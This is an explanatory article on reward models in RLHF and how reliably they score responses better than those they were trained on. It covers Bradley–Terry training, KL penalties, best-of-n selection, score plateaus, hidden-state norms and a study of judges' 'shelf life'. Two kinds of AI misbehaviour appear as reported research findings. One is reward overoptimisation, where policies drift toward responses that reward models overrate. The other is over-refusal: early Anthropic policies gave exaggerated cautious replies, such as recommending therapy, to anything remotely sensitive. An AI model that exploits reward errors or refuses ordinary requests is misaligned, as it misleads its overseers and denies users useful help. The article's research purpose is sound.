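# Reward models on responses better than their training data

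## How reward models are trained and which responses they see

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, a single number that should be higher the more people would like the response. Developers of chat assistants need one because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. The developers collect many of these choices, fit a reward model to them, and then train the assistant's language model (the neural network that writes the text) to produce responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) surveys what can go wrong at each stage. Developers also use the scores to filter training data and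 to pick the best of several draft answers (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, *RewardBench 2*, 2025).

A reward model is trained on people's choices between responses written by particular language models. Later it has to score different responses, either from the assistant as it improves in training or from a newer model. If these are better than any in the original comparisons, the training procedure doesn't guarantee sensible scores. The scores may stop rising with quality, put good responses in the wrong order, or rise with some surface habit that happened to accompany quality in the original data.

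The gap in age alone can be large. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, released over 40,000 human comparisons of responses from 17 models that were popular in August 2024. In November 2026 Chen, Zhao and colleagues, in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), still used that dataset, among others, to train new reward models. (Theirs write out an assessment before giving a verdict. A model that grades or compares responses in text like this is a judge; the reward models described below output only a number.)

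### From one prompt to one score

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a paid crowdworker types a request into a chat window, sees two responses, and picks the more helpful and honest one. The responses sometimes come from one model and sometimes from two. The prompt, the two responses and the worker's choice make up a preference pair. The models that wrote the responses are called generators.

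Nearly all the models that generated responses in that project had 52 billion parameters. One of them, an early assistant with no RLHF training, wrote the responses for the first 44,000 helpfulness comparisons. For the next 52,000, the model usually wrote 16 responses, and an early reward model chose which ones the worker saw. The responses for the last 22,000 came from assistants already trained with RLHF.

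Wang and colleagues instead had two different models answer each prompt, and three to five annotators rated each pair on a six-step scale from the first response being much better to the second being much better. The team averaged the three ratings that agreed most and discarded pairs on which even those three were far apart. The models ranged from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma to the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron 4, so the training responses were a broad mixture. Earlier public datasets were narrower, and Wang and colleagues criticize them for drawing on a few models that look weak by 2025 standards.

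To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model and add a layer that outputs a single number. They then need a rule that connects two scores to one human choice. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

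When two responses have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Chess ratings use the same curve, and Bai and colleagues equate one point of reward-model score with about 174 Elo points.

Training minimises a loss, which for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice:

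loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected)

Suppose the model scores response A one point higher than response B. The loss is 0.31 if the worker chose A and 1.31 if the worker chose B. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the score difference equals the probability the model gave to the choice the worker didn't make, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Once the preferred response leads by five points, the gradient is below 0.01, so further training on the pair barely changes the scores.

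These formulas depend only on the difference r(A) − r(B), so adding 100 to the score of every response to one prompt doesn't change the loss. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that such a shift also doesn't change the best policy in the reinforcement learning problem below. A score of 4 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

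A prompt's offset, the amount added to the scores of all its responses, matters when scores are compared between prompts, for instance to keep the top 30% of a large dataset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, subtracted from each score the average score of reference responses to the same prompt. This didn't change any ranking within a prompt, but the selected responses were less helpful for all six reward models in their main test, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. So the offsets carry some information in practice, even though the Bradley–Terry loss on same-prompt pairs doesn't constrain them. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory also allows training on comparisons between prompts.

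The pairs constrain only the differences in score between the responses that people compared. The score for a much better answer to the same prompt depends on how the network generalises. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes this as an underdetermined regression problem, because many scoring functions fit the feedback perfectly and almost all of them are wrong somewhere outside it.

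### What developers do with the score

In reinforcement learning, the language model under training is the policy. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (often one called proximal policy optimisation, PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. The standard objective also charges a price for moving away from the starting model:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

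Here x is a prompt, y is a response written by the policy π, π₀ is the starting model, and E is an average over prompts and responses. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the policy's responses, measured in nats. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as the policy favours responses that the starting model would rarely write. The number β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised.

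This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues use as the starting point of their method:

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

At the exact optimum, each response's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Malik and colleagues mostly set β to 0.05 in their PPO experiments. At that setting, scoring one point higher than another response would multiply a response's odds relative to the other by e²⁰, or about 485 million. Real training runs stop short of the optimum, but they also shift probability toward higher-scoring responses.

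Rafailov and colleagues write that one purpose of the KL term is to keep the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate. Developers vary a good deal in how strongly they apply it. Bai and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001 and thought the term might be unnecessary. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set the coefficient to zero in most of their runs after finding that the term acted much like stopping training earlier.

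Best-of-n selection uses the reward model's score without training the generator. The generator writes n responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove that the selected response outscores an ordinary one at most n/(n+1) of the time, and that the KL divergence from the original model is at most log n − (n−1)/n. For n = 16, these bounds are 94% and 1.8 nats. Their derivation also shows that the chance of all n samples scoring below quantile τ of the generator's distribution is τⁿ, so half of all best-of-16 selections come from roughly the top 4% of the generator's responses.

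An ordinary preference pair is two plain draws. If one generator writes both responses independently, about one pair in fifty contains a response from its top 1%. Both responses come from the top 1% in only one pair out of 10,000, and only such a pair shows directly how to order two responses that good. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both concentrate on responses in this range. Bai and colleagues saw this in an early training run. On prompts that tried to provoke harmful answers, the policy's scores moved to the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, while on ordinary requests for help they stayed inside the usual range. Casper and colleagues write that a reward model is typically inaccurate away from its training distribution, "which is precisely where the policy will learn to go".

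### Coverage, gold reward and accuracy

Responses from the current policy are on-policy, and all others are off-policy. An on-policy dataset can become off-policy without changing, because training changes the policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, a 2025 survey, calls the off-policy nature of preference data a major bottleneck for reward modelling.

Coverage is the broader notion of how well the preference pairs represent the responses that the reward model will have to score. Chaudhari and colleagues define output coverage as the share of all possible outputs that have received feedback. That share is close to zero for any dataset, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (word fragments) allows about 10⁴⁵⁰ texts of 100 tokens. More useful definitions measure how well one policy's responses represent another's, as in *Coverage Improvement and Fast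 Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026). A reward model can still be useful when coverage is poor. Bai and colleagues collected almost all their data from 52-billion-parameter models, so the writing of much smaller models was unfamiliar to their reward models. Policies more than fifty times smaller still improved when trained with these reward models, though less stably.

Researchers can't check a reward model's scores against the true preferences behind people's choices, because nobody has access to those, and asking people again at every step costs too much. Experiments therefore use a gold reward, a standard that the researchers treat as true. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as gold, had it label 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They could then check any response against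 the gold score without asking people again. In *Chasing the Tail* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues used a strong language model, GPT-4.1, as gold. The results apply to human preferences only as far as the gold reward matches people's judgments, and the gold reward may also be unreliable on very good responses.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred response the higher score. Guessing gets 50%. In most categories of the RewardBench 2 test, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing gets 25%.

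Calibration concerns the size of the lead as well as its direction. If a reward model is well calibrated, people should prefer the higher-scoring response in 73% of pairs whose scores differ by one point, as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. Doubling every score of a well-calibrated model would leave its accuracy unchanged but make it overconfident. (In reinforcement learning, doubling the scores has the same effect as halving β.) Bai and colleagues found that their helpfulness reward model was very well calibrated on held-out data of the kind it had trained on, though calibration worsened at high scores.

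Both measures are computed on a particular set of pairs, so a good score on one set may not carry over to another use. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark accuracy and the quality of best-of-16 selection. The link was much weaker with PPO. Across 17 reward models, results levelled off once accuracy was decent, and they dropped sharply if the reward model and the policy started from different fine-tuned models. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct worked badly for training a Tulu 3 policy, even though both derive from the same Llama base model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a similar gap for judges, where some half-trained checkpoints worked better as the training reward than the fully trained version.

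### Two meanings of "stronger", and a different problem with labels

Writers on this subject use "stronger responses" to mean either the better samples from the same generator or the output of a more capable model. The better samples, such as the generator's best answer out of 16, share its style and knowledge, and the training pairs probably contain a few like them. A more capable model's output may include arguments, facts or kinds of subtle error that no generator in the dataset produced. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) studies this second case, which it calls "future-proofing", by testing judges trained on responses from today's models on responses from later ones.

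The distinction affects what a developer can do. Zhang and colleagues note that the starting model rarely produces very good responses, so collecting them takes an enormous number of samples. A more capable model produces them easily, but they are off-policy, and the reward model may learn to recognise that model's habits instead of quality. A policy in reinforcement learning begins by favouring the starting model's better responses, since the exponential formula only reweights what that model could already write. After enough training, it may favour responses that were so improbable at the start that no realistic dataset would have contained one, and the distinction between the two meanings then becomes less clear.

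A separate problem arises when the data contains good responses but the labellers can't tell which are better. Casper and colleagues cite work by Saunders and others in which people checking model-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. Research on weak-to-strong generalisation creates this situation on purpose. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), for example, a stronger reward model learns from preference pairs labelled by a weaker model. Better labelling can correct bad labels but can't supply missing responses, so a project may well need both better labels and new responses.

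Casper and colleagues list labelling mistakes and poor generalisation as separate failures, because a reward model can generalise badly even from correct labels. The experiments of Gao and colleagues come close to isolating poor generalisation. A gold reward model supplied their labels, always marking the response it scored higher as preferred, so the labels were correct by definition. As optimisation continued, the gold score of the responses produced by selection or training still rose at first and later fell, an effect known as overoptimisation. Labelling mistakes cannot explain this, and missing coverage is a plausible cause. But small reward models trained on limited data also make ordinary errors, and strong selection on a noisy score will favour responses that those errors overrate.

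## How scores behave beyond the range of the training pairs

Suppose that every response in a preference dataset makes between two and five correct points, and that people like a response better the more correct points it makes. Write k for the number of points. If a response's true score is simply k, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the chance that people will prefer it to any other response. A reward model trained on these choices could end up with any of the following functions, among many others:

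| Correct points (k) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising: k | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Flat: min(k, 5) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Falling: k up to 5, then 10 − k | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The rows are the same up to five points, so the three functions predict the same probability for every training pair and have the same loss. More pairs from this range wouldn't distinguish them. Suppose a better model then writes one response with nine correct points and another with seven. The rising function gives the nine-point response a 0.88 chance of winning, which is right. The flat function gives it 0.50, because both responses score 5. The falling function gives it 0.12, which reverses the true order. A range where quality still rises but scores don't, as with the flat function above five points, is called a plateau.

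All three functions get the same accuracy on held-out pairs from the same generators, because those responses also stay between two and five points. Even a test with stronger responses may miss a plateau if it pairs them with weak ones. The flat function scores a nine-point response one point above a four-point response, so it picks the right winner, but it gives that response a 73% chance of winning when the true figure is 99%.

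In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) writes that a reward model's extrapolation away from the labelled data is "learned rather than observed". In Zhao's example, a rater compares two answers to a medical question and prefers the cautious one because the shorter one leaves out a critical caveat. That choice doesn't show how much the rater valued caution or brevity, or which of two longer answers they would pick.

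### Which function training tends to produce

The problem may be less severe in practice than it looks in the table. A real reward model uses the same parameters for tens of thousands of prompts. Nine correct points may be rare in answers to a hard question and routine in answers to an easy one, so the network could learn from the easy prompts that more correct points are better and apply this to the hard ones. A score that keeps rising in a straight line is also a simpler function than one that bends at exactly five correct points. Extrapolation from weak pairs does sometimes succeed, but the loss doesn't guarantee it, and there is at least one general reason to expect a plateau.

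*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move away from the training distribution, a network's predictions often converge to a constant. This constant is often close to the best prediction the network could make without using the input. The result is about neural networks in general, so applying it to reward models is an inference. If it applies, two sufficiently unfamiliar responses would get about the same score, and the predicted probability that one beats the other would be near 50%, whatever their quality.

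Without training pairs that compare unfamiliar responses with familiar ones, the loss doesn't determine the level of such a plateau. If the plateau lay in the middle of the training scores, an excellent but unfamiliar response would score below a familiar good one, and a policy would get more reward by writing the familiar one. It's also unclear how unfamiliar an excellent response is to the network. A nine-point answer in ordinary assistant prose may be much closer to the training data than a page of gibberish is.

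Scores in image generation show what looks like a plateau. *CAST* (2026) compared PickScore, a preference model from 2023, with GenEval 2, which checks piece by piece whether an image matches its prompt, on 307,772 images from four strong image generators. PickScore's average for each generator fell between 0.887 and 0.907, while GenEval 2's averages ranged from 0.734 to 0.829. The spread of PickScore's individual scores was under 5% of their average, compared with 18–23% for GenEval 2.

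This is suggestive at best, because adding a constant to all the scores would change that percentage without changing any ranking. People might also like the four generators' images about equally, even if one generator more often draws the wrong number of objects. A better test would be to have people choose between images with nearly equal PickScores and check whether their choices agree.

### Why so few pairs come from the top

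In the example, no generator wrote a nine-point answer. Real generators usually can write one, but very rarely do. If the two responses in each pair are sampled independently, one pair in 10,000 has both responses in the generator's top 1%, and one in a million has both in the top 0.1%.

The first batch of helpfulness data from Bai and colleagues had 44,000 comparisons. If both responses in each comparison were independent draws from one generator, we would expect only 0.04 pairs in which both responses were in the generator's top 0.1%, so most likely there were none. About 88 pairs would contain exactly one such response. Those pairs show that a top response beats an ordinary one, but the flat function in the table already ranks them in that order.

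Selecting responses before labelling helps somewhat. If a perfect selector chose each response in a pair from its own 16 drafts, each would fall in the top 0.1% about 1.6% of the time, and both would do so in about one pair in 4,000. That is about 13 pairs in a dataset of 52,000 comparisons, the size of Bai and colleagues' second batch. To collect such pairs on purpose, a developer needs roughly a thousand drafts per response and some way of recognising the good one, which is the task the reward model is being trained to do. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the scarcity essentially forces developers to use off-policy data.

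The scarcity matters because optimisation reaches this region quite easily. With accurate scores, the best of 1,000 drafts falls in the top 0.1% about 63% of the time. By the bound from Beirami and colleagues, this selection moves the output distribution by at most 5.9 nats.

The one-in-a-million figure assumes that a single model writes all the responses. If several models of different strengths write them, answers as good as a weak model's best 0.1% may be routine for a strong one, so the training pairs cover that level of quality much better. Pairs are still scarce at the top of the strongest model's range.

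Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on pairs from their own data in which both responses scored above a threshold, and accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They give three possible reasons: sophisticated responses may be harder to tell apart, the training data contains few of them, and two high-scoring responses will usually have similar scores. The last would lower accuracy even for a perfect reward model, because people's choices between nearly equal responses are close to random. The decline is therefore consistent with the scarcity argument, but it doesn't show how much of the drop scarcity caused.

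### Unlimited data and the wrong kind of function

A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so with unlimited samples even a weak generator would eventually produce many pairs that compare a nine-point response with a seven-point one. The flat and falling functions would then have a higher loss than the rising one.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show why this may still not be enough. Let θ₁ be the reward-model parameters with the lowest possible loss on pairs from the starting model, given unlimited data. Let θ₂ be the parameters with the lowest possible loss on pairs from the current policy, and let L₂ be the loss on the policy's pairs. Then

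L₂(θ₁) ≥ L₂(θ₂)

This follows from the definition of θ₂. If some setting of the parameters reproduced people's preferences exactly, it would have the lowest loss on both sets of pairs, and the two sides would be equal. If no setting does, the reward model is misspecified, and the two sides can differ. Some errors are then unavoidable, and training leaves them where the training responses are rare.

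For example, suppose people's true score for a response rises by one point per 100 words up to 300 words, then falls by one point per 100 words. Suppose also that the reward model can only score a response by multiplying its length by a fixed number. The best-fitting slope is plus one point per 100 words if the starting model writes responses of 100 to 300 words, and minus one if the trained policy writes 300 to 500 words. The reward model fitted to the starting model's responses therefore gives a 400-word answer a 73% chance of beating a 300-word answer, when the true chance is 27%. If one training pair in a million contains a longer response, those pairs get one millionth of the weight in the average loss, so the slope hardly moves however many pairs the developer collects.

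Statisticians call this covariate shift under misspecification. Ackermann and colleagues draw a picture of it with a toy problem in which a "response" is just a point on a square and the true reward is a bumpy surface over that square. They gave the reward model one hidden layer of four units, which is very small for a bumpy surface. It was accurate near the centre, where the initial policy put its points. As training moved the policy outward, accuracy dropped quickly, and the true reward rose at first and then worsened. (They correct for the shift by giving more weight to old pairs that resemble the current policy's output.)

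It's fair to ask whether an argument based on a four-unit reward model matters for the networks with billions of parameters used to train chat assistants. Ackermann and colleagues assume it does, on the grounds that human preferences generally lie outside what a reward model can express. One reason to agree is that there is no single human preference to express. Zhao points out that raters differ, for instance on how to weigh brevity against completeness, and a majority can even prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no single score can represent. It's hard to say how large the resulting error is in a big model, and with real datasets of some tens of thousands of pairs, lack of examples may well be the larger problem.

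Using the term "covariate shift" also assumes that the responses change while people's verdict on any given pair stays the same, which may not hold for long. Bai and colleagues noticed that the rating gaps between their models had shrunk since an earlier experiment. They attribute this mainly to a change in how they sampled responses, but they also mention that workers who had grown used to better assistants may have come to expect more. If standards rise, some of the old labels become wrong even for the old responses.

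### Features that stop tracking quality

In the word-count example, length was a good guide to quality in one range and a bad guide in another. Zhao describes how a reward model could come to rely on it. Annotators often prefer detailed answers to terse ones because the terse ones leave out important qualifications, and a reward model can fit many of these choices by scoring length. Nearly all strong responses include the qualifications, so extra length among them no longer indicates quality and may just be padding. The annotators' labels were right for the pairs they saw, and length did correlate with quality in that data.

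Reward models can overvalue confidence in the same way. Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on a small set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In one comparison, a user asks how US presidential elections work. The better response is an unhelpful but honest admission of ignorance. The worse response is presented as text from a government website and explains the electoral college fluently, but it gives the total number of electors as 270 and the number needed to win as 250 (the real figures are 538 and 270). The reward models scored the worse response much higher. They also erred by a wide margin in two other comparisons, where they scored polished, subtly misleading text above an honest "I don't know".

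Anthropic researchers had written the misleading answer, whereas all the training responses came from language models. Bai and colleagues suggest that this unfamiliarity may explain why the answer fooled the reward models. That's plausible, because perhaps a fluent, specific answer from a 2022 language model was usually at least better than a refusal, while a skilled writer can make a falsehood fluent and specific. But the labels may also have contributed. Bai and colleagues didn't expect their crowdworkers to check facts, and the workers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. A reward model that learned from these preferences to favour confident answers would make the same error on familiar text. The reward models still got 86% of the test's comparisons right, against an average of 75% for people.

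A related problem arises when the responses in the training pairs are all good. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a baseline method that keeps training a reward model on the policy's own responses, treating the highest-scoring response in each group as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. In one group, these were "Color cinematography" (scored 7.719) and "Color motion-picture photography" (7.469), both correct answers to the same question. Training on that pair pushes the two scores further apart, even though the responses differ only in wording.

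The effect should be milder with human labels, because annotators can report that they barely prefer one response, and Bai and colleagues discarded the comparisons with the weakest stated preference. But style probably decides a larger share of the remaining choices as good responses get closer in quality. So even from pairs at the top of the range, a reward model may learn less about quality than expected from their number.

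### The size of the hidden state

So far the argument has treated the reward model as a box that turns responses into scores. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, looked inside it for a cause of poor generalisation. The language model at the core of a reward model turns a prompt and response into a long vector, the hidden state h. A final layer with weights W turns this vector into the score:

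r(x, y) = W · h(x, y) = ‖W‖ · ‖h(x, y)‖ · cos ψ

The double bars mark a vector's length, or norm, and ψ is the angle between the two vectors. A response can therefore score highly because its hidden state points in the right direction or has a large norm.

The Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses widens, even when the model already orders them correctly. Hong and colleagues found that the norm of W stayed close to 1 during training, so most of the widening had to come from the hidden states. The distance between the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses grew on average and became more variable, with a tail of very large values. The norms of the hidden states fell in a different range for prompts and responses outside the training set. Regardless of quality, a large norm could then inflate the score of an unfamiliar response,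 and small norms could push the scores of several good responses close together.

To measure generalisation, the team trained reward models on 51,200 examples with responses from 17 language models, using a larger public reward model as the gold standard. They then tested the reward models on new prompts, once with responses from the same 17 models and once with responses from four other models. They measured agreement with the gold ranking by Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The standard reward model's tau fell from 0.705 on responses from the familiar models to 0.587 on responses from the unfamiliar ones. Leaving ties aside, the share of pairs it ordered correctly fell from about 85% to 79%.

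The four unfamiliar models were small (at most about 7 billion parameters), and Hong and colleagues didn't choose them for being better than the original 17. The drop therefore shows the effect of an unfamiliar source rather than higher quality.

As a remedy, Hong and colleagues added a penalty to the loss, equal to a small constant times the square of the average score in each training batch. Hidden-state norms varied less in reward models trained with the penalty, and these models' scores matched the gold reward more closely in all their test conditions. When Hong and colleagues trained a policy with the standard reward model, the gold score stopped improving in the second half of training while the reward model's score kept rising. The gold score kept improving when they used a reward model trained with the penalty. They suggest that the standard reward model may give a poor signal among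 high-reward responses, where hidden states tend to have large norms.

Two variations of the loss support the idea that norms matter. A loss that pushes chosen and rejected scores further apart gave consistently lower accuracy than the standard loss. Dividing the size of the scores out of the loss also did worse in every condition, so the norm seems to carry some information about quality.

It's less clear why the penalty works. Hong and colleagues derive a gradient for each response that is proportional to its own score. But differentiating the penalty gives every response in a batch the same gradient, proportional to the batch's average score. Over many random batches, this mainly limits how much a pair's average score varies between prompts, which the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't constrain.

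On RM-Bench, a public test that includes pairs with only subtle differences, the strongest penalty raised accuracy on the hard pairs from 47.8% to 55.7% but lowered it on the easy pairs from 88.4% to 81.9%. Overall accuracy stayed at about 70%. For a policy that already writes good responses, the gain on hard pairs may matter more than the loss on easy ones, since the differences left to reward are mostly subtle. But large norms seem to be only one cause of bad scores on unfamiliar responses, and narrowing the spread of norms doesn't supply the comparisons missing from the training data.

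### Anthropic's harmlessness data

A 2022 project by Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic included a dataset that lacked responses from the top of the quality range. Besides the helpfulness comparisons, crowdworkers produced about 44,000 comparisons while trying to provoke the assistant into saying something harmful. At each turn they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and the conversation continued from that reply. For training, the other reply counted as better.

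Bai and colleagues continued every conversation from the worse reply so that workers could fully explore how the assistant might misbehave. As a side effect, the later turns mostly followed an assistant that had already misbehaved. The reward model therefore got many examples of replies to avoid but, beyond the first turn, no examples of a sophisticated reply to a harmful request.

Bai and colleagues had such a reply in mind, in which the assistant would explain why the request was harmful and perhaps try to talk the person out of it. They nicknamed this skill "hostage negotiation". A flat refusal is much easier to learn, because the policy only has to recognise a harmful request and say that it can't answer. If the data compares refusals with harmful replies but hardly ever with skilful negotiation, a refusal corresponds to the five-point response in the table, and the pairs don't show whether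 any reply should score higher.

Early in the project, many policies trained on this data gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy or other professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. The reward model scored these policies very highly on harmful requests, even though they were much less useful as assistants. Because of these replies, and because harmlessness scores had climbed into the upper tail of the training data, Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness.

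This fits a plateau, but Bai and colleagues also raise another explanation. If the standard is "least harmful", a refusal may be the best possible reply, and more data wouldn't rank anything above it. The problem would then be what they asked the workers to judge. Both explanations could be partly right. They didn't separate the two, because their immediate fix was to use a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, which leaves the harmlessness comparisons unchanged.

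The plan was for workers to pick the best reply in future. In an early attempt at something similar, some workers got confused when they had to provoke the assistant into harm and then choose its least harmful reply, and they often entered the wrong choice.

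## Measured accuracy on responses from stronger generators

The closest thing to a direct measurement is in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, which trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. In all 15 comparisons, the judges did worse on the stronger models' answers, by 0.1 to 6.2 percentage points. But judges with no such training also did worse on those answers, so the drop can't all be due to the training data.

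### How the judges learned and what the test measured

The researchers used questions with known answers: 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems from the DeepScaleR dataset and 12,000 multiple-choice questions on 14 subjects from MMLU-Pro. Nine open models answered each question 20 times. On the maths problems, four models were right in 17–26% of attempts and are classed as weak generators (Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B). The other five were right in 42–50% and are classed as strong generators (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 7B and 32B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small 24B). The models split into the same two groups on MMLU-Pro.

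Each pair consists of a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, both from the same generator, so a judge can't pick the winner by recognising which model wrote it. The weak and strong sets cover the same questions, so harder questions can't explain a lower score on the strong set.

Half of the strong generators' answers in this test are therefore wrong. The judges had to distinguish a capable model's correct answer from its incorrect one, which is different from ranking two good answers. The strong generators also failed at least half of the maths problems, so the test doesn't cover models that are nearly always right.

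The researchers fine-tuned three language models as judges and never trained a judge on its own answers. GPT-4o wrote several assessments of each training pair. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained the judge to imitate the assessments that reached the right verdict. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained it to make those assessments more likely relative to the ones that reached the wrong verdict. A third recipe combined SFT and DPO.

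A judge got credit for a pair only if it picked the correct answer in both orders of presentation, so a judge that guesses at random each time would score 25% on average.

Write A(weak, strong) for the accuracy of a judge trained on weak generators' answers and tested on strong generators' answers, always on questions that weren't in its training set. The three main measures are then

future-proofing = A(weak, strong) − A(weak, weak)

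refresh advantage = A(strong, strong) − A(weak, strong)

backward compatibility = A(strong, weak) − A(weak, weak)

Future-proofing follows one judge as the generators improve. The refresh advantage compares two judges on the same strong answers, and backward compatibility compares the same two judges on weak answers. On the maths problems, the differences in percentage points were:

| Judge | Recipe | Future-proofing | Refresh advantage | Backward compatibility |
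|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | −4.2 | +0.3 | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT + DPO | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.9 |
| Ministral 8B | SFT | −4.0 | +2.0 | −3.3 |
| Ministral 8B | DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 |
| Ministral 8B | SFT + DPO | −3.5 | +7.6 | +2.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | SFT | −0.9 | +1.1 | −1.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | SFT + DPO | −6.2 | +5.9 | −2.9 |

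The effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, where the researchers trained only the two Mistral-family judges. Future-proofing ranged from −0.1 to −1.8 and the refresh advantage from +1.3 to +4.4. Each test set had 2,500 pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of about one point, and the smallest of these values could easily be noise.

Neither model size nor recipe consistently predicts future-proofing. The refresh advantage is more regular. Every judge gained less from strong answers with plain SFT than with DPO, whether DPO was used alone or combined with SFT.

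### Harder answers or stale training data

It's tempting to read the negative future-proofing values as the cost of training on weak answers. The same three models before any fine-tuning are a useful check on this. Averaging the maths results over the judges and recipes gives:

| | Tested on weak generators' answers | Tested on strong generators' answers |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 35.1% | 31.6% |
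| Fine-tuned on weak generators' answers | 54.5% | 50.9% |
| Fine-tuned on strong generators' answers | 53.4% | 55.0% |

The models without fine-tuning did 3.5 points worse on the strong generators' answers, and the judges fine-tuned on weak answers did 3.6 points worse. The strong generators' pairs may be harder to judge, which would account for almost all of the average future-proofing loss.

*Variation in Verification* (2025) also reports that as generators get stronger, verifiers (models that decide whether a single solution is right) still recognise nearly all correct solutions but catch substantially fewer incorrect ones. Weak generators often make obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves, and these are rarer in stronger models. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found a similar pattern among much more capable models on difficult open-ended mathematics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet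 4 were all better at spotting errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, than errors by the other two.

The refresh advantage is better evidence about training data, because both judges are tested on the same strong answers. It averages 4.1 points on the maths problems. At least part of that gain comes from the match between training and test, since the judges trained on strong answers were 1.1 points worse on weak ones. On MMLU-Pro, the average refresh advantage was 2.7 points, and judges trained on strong answers were also slightly better on weak ones, by 0.7 points on average. It is therefore more plausible there that strong generators' answers are better training material for any purpose.

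The table also contains some good news for anyone with an old dataset. Fine-tuning on weak generators' answers raised accuracy on strong ones from 31.6% to 50.9%, and fine-tuning on strong answers raised it to 55.0%. The old answers therefore delivered more than four-fifths of the available improvement. (The strong generators were right only about twice as often as the weak ones. A larger gap might well cost more, but the experiment doesn't test one.)

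### Continued training and new questions

A developer might prefer to update an old judge rather than train a new one. The researchers tested this with DPO on the maths problems by giving each judge trained on weak answers one more pass of training on strong answers. In their main setting, the future-proofing gap shrank for all three judges, to between −0.4 and −2.9 points. They conclude that, for the two Mistral-family judges, this update removes most of the advantage of training a new judge on strong answers.

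The accuracies are less encouraging. On strong answers, the updated judges still trailed judges trained only on strong answers by 3.7 to 4.3 points. The Llama judge improved from 33.9% to 37.2%. Ministral 8B stayed at about 54.8%, and its gap narrowed because it got worse on weak answers. Mistral Small 24B gained less than a point on strong answers and lost 1.7 on weak ones. When the researchers let the update move the judges further from where they started, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B both ended up worse on strong answers than before the update. One extra pass is little training, so these results are only weak evidence against updating in general, but they do show that the future-proofing gap can shrink without the judge getting better.

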